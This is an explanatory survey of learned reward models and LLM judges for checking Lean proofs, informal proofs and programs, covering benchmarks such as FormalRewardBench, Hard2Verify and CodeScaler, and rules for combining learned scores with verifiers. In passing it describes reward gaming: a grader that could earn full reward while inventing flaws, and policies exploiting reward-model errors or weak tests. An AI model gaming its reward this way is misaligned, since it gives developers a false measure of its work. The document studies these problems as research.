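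Lean gives the same verdict to a proof that fails on its last line as to one that was wrong from the start, so a model in training learns nothing from a near miss. A learned score could in principle reward partial progress. To compare candidates for this role, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) built *FormalRewardBench*, a set of 250 pairs published in May 2026. Each pair has a valid and an invalid Lean proof of an olympiad-level problem. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to produce the invalid proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

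- a single small change to a valid proof, such as swapping `h1` and `h2`
- a specialised prover's failed attempt, with added comments that defend its reasoning
- Python code in place of a Lean proof
- a typical prover mistake, such as using the wrong lemma
- a long, elaborate proof that fails

Lean confirmed that each invalid proof, except for the Python code, had valid syntax but failed the check. Only in the single-change pairs are the two proofs otherwise identical. In the other pairs, they can differ in style or author, so a model may pick the valid proof without following the logic.

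The team tested 26 models, including general language models, trained LLM judges and specialised provers, but no scalar chat reward models. In the pointwise test, each model graded the two proofs separately and had to give the valid one a higher grade, with ties counted as failures. In the pairwise test, each model saw the two proofs together, in both orders, and had to choose the valid one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

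| Model | Type | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | trained judge | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B | trained judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | prover | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | trained judge | 18.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | prover | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The provers did poorly even though they write Lean proofs well. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that the provers trained on correct proofs and never learned to recognise errors. Some very low scores probably reflect unusable output that was counted as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, got 0% in the pairwise test. The researchers conclude that it consistently chose the wrong proof, but to do so in every pair, it would have to distinguish valid from invalid proofs perfectly.

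The type of error mattered a great deal:

| Model (pairwise) | Small change | Added comments | Python | Typical mistake | Long proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% |

CompassJudger, a trained judge, averaged 35.2%, but much of that came from recognizing that Python code is not Lean. Without the Python pairs, its average drops to 19%, below random guessing. It almost never preferred a valid proof to a long invalid one. Claude's figures average 56%, slightly below its overall score of 59.8%, probably because the overall score leaves out some pairs.

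Results also vary with the test set. GPT-4o scored 44.0% in the pointwise test here but ranked 72.4% of pairs correctly on the Lean proofs in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026). A model trained for that task reached 84.6%.

*FormalRewardBench* doesn't test whether a score rewards partial progress, although that ability motivated the benchmark. Every pair contains a valid proof, which Lean can already identify. Testing for partial progress would require pairs of failed proofs in which one comes closer to succeeding.

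### Why both orders have to agree

A judge that always picks the first proof scores 100% when the valid proof comes first and 0% when it comes second. It averages 50% across the two orders without having to read either proof. If an answer counts only when the judge picks the same proof in both orders, this judge scores 0%.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

| Model | Valid proof first | Valid proof second | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changes with order |
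|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 5.1% | 35.1% |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 34.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 85.9% |

DeepSeek-Prover behaved much like a judge that always picks the first proof. Claude also favoured the first position, but when it chose the same proof in both orders, it was right about 92% of the time. A developer could therefore keep Claude's consistent verdicts and treat the rest as ties. Selene was more consistent than Claude, but it also chose the wrong proof in both orders much more often.

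A scalar reward model has no order bias because it scores each response separately.

### Grading informal proofs

Language models can come close to experts when they only have to accept or reject a proof. For the *Open Proof Corpus*, two people graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so each misjudges about 5% of proofs.

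Dekoninck and colleagues then tested LLM judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Only 36% of the proofs were valid, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored lower, at 61.4%. Four of the models judged their own proofs as well as others', and three of them were least accurate on their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was right on 79.4% of its own proofs and 91.6% of o3's.

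The team also used o4-mini to choose among eight of its own proofs per problem. A single proof was valid 26% of the time. The chosen proof was valid about 36% of the time when o4-mini gave each proof a separate verdict or grade, and 47% of the time when it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament.

Finding the faulty step is harder. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps as correct or wrong in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the solutions were to open-ended olympiad problems. A step also counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so steps 3 and 4 of the proof about odd numbers would fail along with step 2. More than half of Claude's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

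The table gives the harmonic mean of the share of correct items accepted and the share of faulty items caught. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and random guessing scores 50.

| Scorer | Type | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | LLM judge | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLM judge | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
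| Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones. In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input, much as step 2 covers only equal numbers. The human grader caught the gap, but another open model accepted the argument.

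The Qwen process reward model had scored 78.3 on an earlier benchmark of mostly final-answer problems. Pandit and colleagues point out that such models learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is justified.

Assigning partial credit is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Experts and language models graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. The language models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. These results are compatible with GPT-5's 89.3%, because a judge can reject a flawed proof without working out how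 many points it deserves.

### Combining several gradings

Repeated grading helps only if developers choose a suitable rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a judge misses a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a valid proof 10% of the time. With four independent gradings, a flawed proof passes all four only 0.8% of the time, but a valid proof passes all four just 66% of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found this trade-off: requiring unanimity made acceptances more reliable, while majority voting accepted more of the valid proofs. Repeated grading helps less when the gradings tend to miss the same flaws. In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B barely improved on a single one, while letting the model reason for longer helped considerably.

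In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof grader on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's rating of its analysis. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Those ratings came from the second grader, so they are not an independent measure.

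The proof grader then provided the reward for training a proof writer, which also had to assess its own work. Apart from a check on format, the reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A writer that submits a worthless proof therefore gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it correctly explains its faults.

For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the rounds ran out. Human experts then graded the best proofs. They judged its solutions to five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems complete and awarded it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The whole system worked well on these problems, but that doesn't establish how often its grader accepts a flawed proof.

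### Chat reward models have hardly any results on proofs

None of these studies had a scalar chat reward model score the proofs themselves. Ospanov and colleagues came closest. They had language models write 16 gradings of each solution, then used two chat reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, to pick one. The table shows agreement with the expert grades.

| Model writing the gradings | One grading | Majority of 16 | Skywork's choice | ArmoRM's choice |
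|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Both reward models did worse than the majority grade in every row, and ArmoRM never beat a single grading. With 48 solutions, many of these gaps could be due to chance. The reward models were judging written assessments, which may require different abilities than ranking proofs. Reward models rarely appear in this research, so it is unclear how they would rank proofs.

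### Does the formal statement match the problem?

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement and never sees the original problem. Consider two ways to state the claim about odd numbers in Lean:

```lean
theorem general (a b : Int) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)
theorem special (a : Int) (ha : Odd a) : Even (a + a)
```

Lean accepts a valid proof of either theorem, but `special` covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. The mistake from step 2 is now in the statement, where the checker can't detect it. A judge that reads the original problem might catch it. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to fail a proof of something other than what the problem asked.

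*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If a problem requires x > 3 and the translation has x < 3, Z3 reports that each condition can be satisfied on its own, so the verdicts match even though the meanings differ. When a faithful and an unfaithful translation have the same verdict, any score based only on the verdict is the same for both, so its AUC on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

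The researchers labelled translations by using Z3 to check whether each one was logically equivalent to a reference translation. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to answer yes or no from the problem and the translation alone, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This method reached an AUC of 0.961 on 950 machine-written translations, 260 of which had the right verdict but the wrong meaning. An outcome reward model trained on the same data reached 0.762. Much of that gap seems to come from the outcome reward model scoring translations piece by piece, because a conventional classifier trained on whole translations reached 0.920 in a separate comparison, where the yes-or-no method reached 0.983.

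All of these scorers learned from equivalence labels, not chat preferences. The translations were for Z3, so the figures may not carry over to Lean. The labels also depend on the reference translation, so if the reference misstates the problem, a scorer can learn to approve the same misstatement.

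## What training on correctness labels changes

A chat reward model may misjudge a program because human preference labels taught it to reward the wrong features. In that case, developers can keep the model and retrain it on pairs labelled by unit tests. The model may also fail because a single pass through the network is too little computation to find the bug, and then it needs to reason before giving a verdict. Researchers have tried both approaches.

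### How tests label pairs

To build the pairs, developers sample several programs for each problem, run them on the tests, and pair a program that passes every test with one that fails. In the counting functions example, the list [1, 5, 10] makes the terse function the preferred one, regardless of the other's comments. Problems where every sample passes or every sample fails produce no pairs, so no label reflects only taste. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same.

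In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a second-generation Skywork model. They first trained a separate policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. The policy wrote eight programs per problem, and they kept the programs from steps 100 to 250, which yielded 52,574 pairs. The programs range from poor to good because the policy was improving over those steps. They then continued training the Skywork model on the pairs and called the result CodeScaler.

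In about 30% of the training pairs, the rejected program solves a different problem. Adding these pairs raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990 on a held-out test that included such mismatched programs. Training can therefore teach a scorer to compare a program with its problem, at least when the two are unrelated.

Correctness labels are only as reliable as the tests used to produce them. Zhu and colleagues describe a machine-written problem about arranging flowers that allows inputs up to 30, but its tests only go up to 9, so a program that tries every arrangement passes even though it is far too slow for the larger inputs. The team also built a second reward model from a dataset with machine-written tests. A policy trained on that model's scores solved 11.6% of Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0% for a policy trained on CodeScaler's scores.

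### The same reward model with new labels

CodeScaler started from the Skywork model's weights, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the labels. The table also includes AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model from the AceCoder project (2025), which labelled programs with automatically written tests. Zhu and colleagues ran all three. The best-of-8 and training columns give average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. Each training column covers one policy trained on DeepCoder problems.

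| Source of the score | RM-Bench code | Best-of-8 | Training Qwen3-8B | Training Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 41.17% | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9% | 40.48% | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9% | 44.15% | 38.56% | 43.35% |
| Unit tests | | | 37.01% | 39.12% |

The new labels improved selection modestly. Another table in the paper lists CodeScaler's best-of-8 accuracy as 42.88%, so its lead over the Skywork model is between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The gap was much larger in training, at 9.2 points for the smaller policy.

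Part of that larger difference comes from two rules in CodeScaler's training runs, not from the labels. The runs gave zero reward to any response without a single block of valid Python, and converted every other score r to ln(1 + e^r), which is always positive. With the same two rules, the original Skywork model reached an average of 32.0%, so the rules account for about 2.7 of the 9.2 points and the new labels for the other 6.6.

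AceCodeRM shows that test labels alone don't guarantee a better scorer. It did slightly worse than the Skywork model at best-of-8 and clearly worse on the code in RM-Bench, yet both policies did better when trained with it. The two models differ in base network and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. AceCoder also treated programs that passed more than 80% of their tests as correct. When Zhu and colleagues used a similar rule with a 70% threshold, the trained policy's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so the loose threshold probably explains little of AceCodeRM's lower scores.

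CodeScaler trained policies better than the unit tests its labels came from. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its denser signal. The policy learns nothing from tests that all eight programs fail, while a learned score can still be higher for the program closest to working. However, CodeScaler had already been trained on test results from the same DeepCoder problems, and the published averages have no error bars, so the 1.55-point lead for the smaller policy is weak evidence.

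Training can also use a learned score on problems without tests. The team added 20,000 machine-written problems, and the policy's accuracy rose from 38.56% to 39.60%. On the same mixture, training with the Skywork model collapsed, as responses became extremely long and their scores dropped. With CodeScaler, accuracy and score rose together even when the team extended a DeepCoder run from the usual 250 steps to 650, though overoptimization could still appear later.

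### What the 87.9% measures

CodeScaler's best-known results are a pairwise accuracy of 87.9% and a correct top choice in 79.8% of groups of eight programs. Both were measured on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote while training on DeepCoder. CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same model and problems, and Zhu and colleagues describe no held-out split, so some of the accuracy may come from memorization. They also equate the 87.9% with an AUC, which suggests that some pairs compare programs written for different problems. The 79.8% depends on how many programs in each group are correct. If six of the eight are correct, a random pick succeeds 75% of the time.

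RM-Bench is a cleaner comparison because CodeScaler was not trained on it. The log-odds calculation used earlier for the first-generation Skywork model roughly estimates how strongly correctness and style affect the rankings. The results below are averages over chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Model size | Correctness: before | Correctness: after | Style: before | Style: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
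| 1.7 billion | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| 4 billion | 1.52 | 1.69 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 1.56 | 1.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The new labels mainly weakened the style bias in the smallest model and mainly strengthened the effect of correctness in the two larger ones. This may be because a small model can learn to stop rewarding polish but lacks the capacity to find many more errors. Although the new pairs contained only code, accuracy rose more in mathematics than in code for all three sizes (4.9 points compared with 3.3 for the largest).

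CodeScaler's remaining mistakes are still associated with how a solution is presented. The incorrect programs it ranked first in their group were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first, and their reasoning was 38% longer. The groups cover different problems, and hard problems produce both longer programs and more failures, so length alone may not have caused the high scores.

In one pair of programs for the same problem, CodeScaler scored the wrong program 7.53 and the correct one 3.97. The task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all black balls (1) to the right and all white balls (0) to the left. The correct program is short. It reads the string from left to right and, at each 0, adds the number of 1s so far. The wrong program is longer, with a comment at nearly every step, and reads from right to left, so it solves the opposite task. For the string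 "10", the correct program returns 1 and the wrong one returns 0. Training on pairs with mismatched programs had taught CodeScaler to reject code for an unrelated problem, but it missed the reversed requirement in this pair.

### Letting the judge solve the problem first

An LLM judge can work out an answer before it compares responses, but the PPE results showed that it may still misjudge problems it can solve. Sun and colleagues define the solve-to-judge gap as the share of solved problems that the judge misjudges.

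In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this on its own. But as a judge, it approved a response that gave the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and rejected one that gave the correct answer, 10.

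Before training, this model judged answers no better on the MATH problems it could solve than on those it could not. It solved 66.0% of the problems and judged 66.8% of all pairs correctly, but misjudged 33.7% of the pairs from problems it could solve. These published figures imply that it was right on about 66% of the pairs from problems it could solve and about 68% of the rest.

The fix rewards the judge for both its own solution and its verdict. The team also trained judges with only one of the two rewards. In the table, the gap is an average over MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, while the accuracy covers all five PPE test sets.

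| Reward during training | PPE correctness accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Right verdict | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Correct solution | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts narrowed the gap by 6.9 points, and also rewarding it for correct solutions narrowed the gap by another 9.3 points. Rewarding only correct solutions made the judge worse at judging than no training at all.

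The judge scored 63.1% on PPE correctness when trained only on mathematics and knowledge questions. Adding human preferences from HelpSteer3 to the training data raised this to 65.5% and left the gap almost unchanged.

A judge can work out the answer and still make errors. Even with the correct answer in the prompt, judges with 7 billion parameters reached only 73–87% on the science questions in GPQA. The team did not measure the gap on code.

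### Training a small model to choose

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained judges that read a whole set of candidate solutions and name the best one. They generated the candidates with Qwen3-1.7B and trained the judges from the same model. Each training prompt contained between 2 and 16 solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The judge reasoned in text, named one solution, and earned a reward if that solution was correct. The correctness labels came from a symbolic checker for mathematics and from unit tests for code.

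The table shows results with eight candidates per problem. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics contest with 30 problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. In each row, the trained selector is the one trained on that row's subject.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Test | One answer | Majority vote | Untrained 1.7B selector | Trained 1.7B selector | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
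| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | | 34.7% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 40.4% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 55.8% | | 55.6% | 56.5% | 67.0% |

The untrained selector also reasons in text, but in the first three rows it did barely better than picking a candidate at random. This small model's reasoning became useful only after training on correctness labels. Larger models depended less on this training. An untrained 8-billion-parameter selector, for example, reached 65.8% on the first row.

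The gains were much smaller on code than on mathematics. With candidates from the smallest model, the trained selector closed 80% of the gap in accuracy between a single answer and oracle selection on AIME 2024, but only 28% on LiveCodeBench. The untrained 8-billion-parameter selector, choosing among the same LiveCodeBench programs, reached 41.2% and closed 64% of the gap, so using a more capable model helped more than training did.

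Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the results on code are weaker because unit tests are noisier labels than answer keys, and because judging code requires attention to more things at once, such as unusual inputs and running time. The selector trained on mathematics did about as well on code as the one trained on code (36.5% and 36.8%). This fits the noisy-label explanation, but it could also mean that both selectors learned the same general ways of checking.

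### Ranking programs by whether they run correctly

In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rank their own programs. A model wrote 64 programs for each of about 10,000 competition problems. The team ran the programs on tests to label them correct or incorrect, divided them into groups of four, and kept the groups that contained at least one of each. The model then reasoned about each group and ranked its programs without running them, and was rewarded for the ranking's pairwise accuracy.

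Training changed both how the model judges code and how it writes code, so the researchers also used the trained model to judge code written by the original model. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6.

| Model | One program, untrained | Best of 4, untrained judge | Best of 4, trained judge | Best of 4, trained judge and programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
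| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

Better judgment added 1.7 to 3.8 points. The true gain may be smaller for the last two models, because the programmer's accuracy on single programs also differed by about a point between the two measurements, even though the programmer hadn't changed.

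The rest of the improvement came from better programs, although the training did not reward writing them. A single program from the trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking was correct 68.5% of the time, about as often as the original model's best of four. When Jiao and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate correct rankings, its judgments improved but its programs did not. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter for writing better code, while the labels alone were enough to improve the model's judgments.

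### New languages, other policies and harder problems

CodeScaler was trained almost entirely on Python programs written by one Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 164 exercises in each of five languages, having it choose from eight programs by Qwen3-8B for each exercise. It beat a random choice in every language, by 1.2 points in JavaScript and 8.0 in Java. But the original Skywork model already had most of this advantage. Compared with Skywork, CodeScaler gained about three exercises in Java, one or fewer in Python, C++ and Go, and none in JavaScript.

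CodeScaler did somewhat better than the Skywork model at judging programs written by models outside the Qwen family. When DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote eight programs for each of 239 CodeContests problems, CodeScaler picked a correct program for 60 problems and the Skywork model did so for 52. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the programs, the counts were 52 and 47.

Neither of these policies is stronger than the one that wrote the training pairs. For stronger policies, the evidence depends on whether developers use the scorer for training or for selecting programs. As a training reward, CodeScaler helped the 14-billion-parameter policy even more than the 8-billion-parameter one, relative to unit tests. At selecting programs, the small judge from Toshniwal and colleagues lost most of its value, closing only 7% of the gap to oracle selection when the candidates came from Qwen3-8B. The same approach still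 worked well in mathematics.

Training also sometimes helps less on harder problems. The judge from Sun and colleagues closed almost two thirds of its solve-to-judge gap on MATH but only about a quarter on GPQA. After Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it improved by 8.6 points on medium LiveCodeBench problems and 5.0 on hard ones. These gains are in best-of-four results and include the effect of the better programs. One of the other models did slightly worse on hard problems from an earlier version of the test.

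### Wrong programs that look right

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied wrong programs that pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the tests. They mixed these "counterfeits" with an equal number of correct programs and asked language models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its specification. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of their mistakes were approving counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the mistakes explain why reasoning may help less with code than with mathematics.

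In one case, the task was to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The program only compared the number of each, so it accepted "><". GPT-3.5 judged this program correct, but when asked to write the function itself, its answer required the closing bracket to come second, which shows a solve-to-judge gap in code. Counterfeits were also no easier to detect on problems that the judging model could solve more often.

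The models also had trouble predicting what a counterfeit returns for a given input. They often gave the correct program's output, even though they had only the code and not the task, apparently because they inferred what the code was meant to do.

This suggests that using test labels makes a scorer's score safer to train on, because the scorer is no longer rewarded for preferring polish, but a scalar model still has to recognise the bug in one pass. Reasoning lets a judge of mathematics work out the answer and compare it with the response, so a judge that finds the sum is 10 can reject 4. Writing its own correct function doesn't help a judge of code in the same way, because another program can look entirely different and still be right. The judge has to trace the program it is grading on an input that exposes the bug, and current training improves this skill only slowly.

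## Combining learned scores with tests and answer checks

A scorer that can't reliably trace a program may still be useful if tests do the tracing. Developers combine learned scores with verifiers in four main ways:

- sending each task to a verifier if one exists and to a learned score otherwise
- adding the learned score to the verifier's result
- letting the verifier separate correct from incorrect responses, and using the learned score only to rank the responses within each group
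- using a learned score to decide which programs to run

### Choosing one reward for each task

The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible. A program that checks answers gives the same result every time and uses almost no compute, while a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. The guide reserves learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as open-ended helpfulness.

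Developers can also switch rewards between stages of training, as DeepSeek did with R1. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek used preference-based training near the end to improve the model's language.

Some requests need both a learned score and tests. If a user wants a counting function and an explanation for beginners, tests can check the function but not the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits such a task into criteria, scores each one, and combines the results into a single reward. One GRPO run can then include both fully and partly checkable tasks. If programs can check every criterion, the method is the same as ordinary training on verifiable rewards.

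### Adding the two scores

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one problem. A and B pass the verifier (v = 1), and C and D fail it (v = 0). A reward model scores them 2, −1, 3 and 0. Adding the two signals gives:

3, 0, 3, 0

The wrong response C ties with A for first place, and the correct response B ties with D for last. In GRPO, the advantages for A, B, C and D are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training makes C more likely and B less likely. With the verifier alone, the advantages would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1.

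Increasing the verifier's weight ranks correct responses above wrong ones only if the weight exceeds the largest lead in reward score that a wrong response has over a correct one. C, which is wrong, leads B, which is correct, by four points, so the weight must be above 4. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, so no fixed weight is guaranteed to be large enough for every group of responses.

*Tulu 3* (2024) tested adding reward-model scores to verifiable rewards during training. Verifiable rewards alone worked better, and the scores seemed to contribute mainly noise.

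In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found much the same in mathematics. They added the scores from an answer checker and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on mathematical correctness, giving the checker a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The trained policies averaged between 55.9% and 58.7% on four test sets, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. The best combination therefore beat the checker by only 0.4 percentage points, even with a reward model specialised for mathematics.

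Addition can help when the check covers something the reward model misses. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), Peng, Qi and colleagues built a system that first routes and then adds. A language model reads the instruction and selects which checks to run. One check looks for factual errors, and the other writes and runs Python code to test requirements such as a word limit. The reward is:

reward = λ × r(x, y) + sum of w_i × a_i(x, y) over the selected checks

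Here a_i is the result of check i, r is ArmoRM's score, and the team set λ and all the weights w_i to 1. The checks do not cover programs or mathematics, so the results only show how well the design works for chat. On three sets of response pairs, ArmoRM averaged 56.5%, GPT-4o mini as a judge averaged 45.9%, and the system combining the two averaged 72.5%. When GPT-4o mini graded the responses directly instead of running the checks, the combined average was only about 58%, so the improvement came from the checks and not from adding a second model.

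Peng and colleagues also used a version based on small open models to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Training on pairs that ArmoRM chose from the policy's own responses lowered the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 54.8% to 51.6%. Training on pairs chosen with the checks added raised it to 55.3%.

This system takes much more computation than a single pass through ArmoRM. The factual check has four steps: finding the differences between two responses, writing queries, gathering evidence and giving a verdict. The router also sometimes chooses the wrong check. For the open version, choosing the right one by hand raised accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%.

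### Letting the verifier decide first

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give a rule that keeps every correct response ahead:

reward = sigmoid(0.5 × r) + (v − 1)

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so a correct response gets a reward between 0 and 1, and an incorrect one gets a reward between −1 and 0, however high the reward model scores it.

Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, so it is not a chat reward model. Its scores still contain an arbitrary constant, which could raise every score for a problem to around 10. The sigmoids of these scores would then all be close to 1, and the rewards would be almost the same as the verifier's.

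The team sampled 32 solutions for each of 66,000 problems, so one pass through the data requires about 2.1 million scores. The effect of this rule is unclear because their main results compare finished models that also differ in data and earlier training.

HERO, the method from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses the same principle but controls the range directly. It first rescales the scores among responses with the same verdict:

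s = (r − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. HERO then sets:

reward = −α + 2αs if v = 0

reward = (1 − β) + 2βs if v = 1

With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems with easily checked answers, incorrect responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The rescaling also removes the arbitrary constant. The table shows the four responses' rewards, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

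| Rule | A: pass, score 2 | B: pass, score −1 | C: fail, score 3 | D: fail, score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Plain addition | 3 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 3 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.73 (+1.31) | 0.38 (+0.57) | −0.18 (−0.60) | −0.50 (−1.27) |
| HERO | 1.05 (+1.09) | 0.95 (+0.90) | 0.05 (−0.90) | −0.05 (−1.09) |

The learned score has more influence under the Qwen2.5-Math rule, which reinforces A more than twice as strongly as B. The constraints in *The Perfect Blend* work similarly, since a high score can't make a response more likely if it breaks a constraint.

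Tao and colleagues compared HERO with each signal alone, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and AceMath-7B-RM. The easy-to-check columns show averages over four test sets. The hard-to-check columns show averages over two test sets with less regular answers, which GPT-4o graded against a reference.

| Training problems | Easy to check: reward model | Easy to check: answer checker | Easy to check: HERO | Hard to check: reward model | Hard to check: answer checker | Hard to check: HERO |
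|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO beat the better of its two signals used alone by 1.7 to 9.2 points. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker 8B, it led by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Replacing the reward model with a 72-billion-parameter version hardly changed the results.

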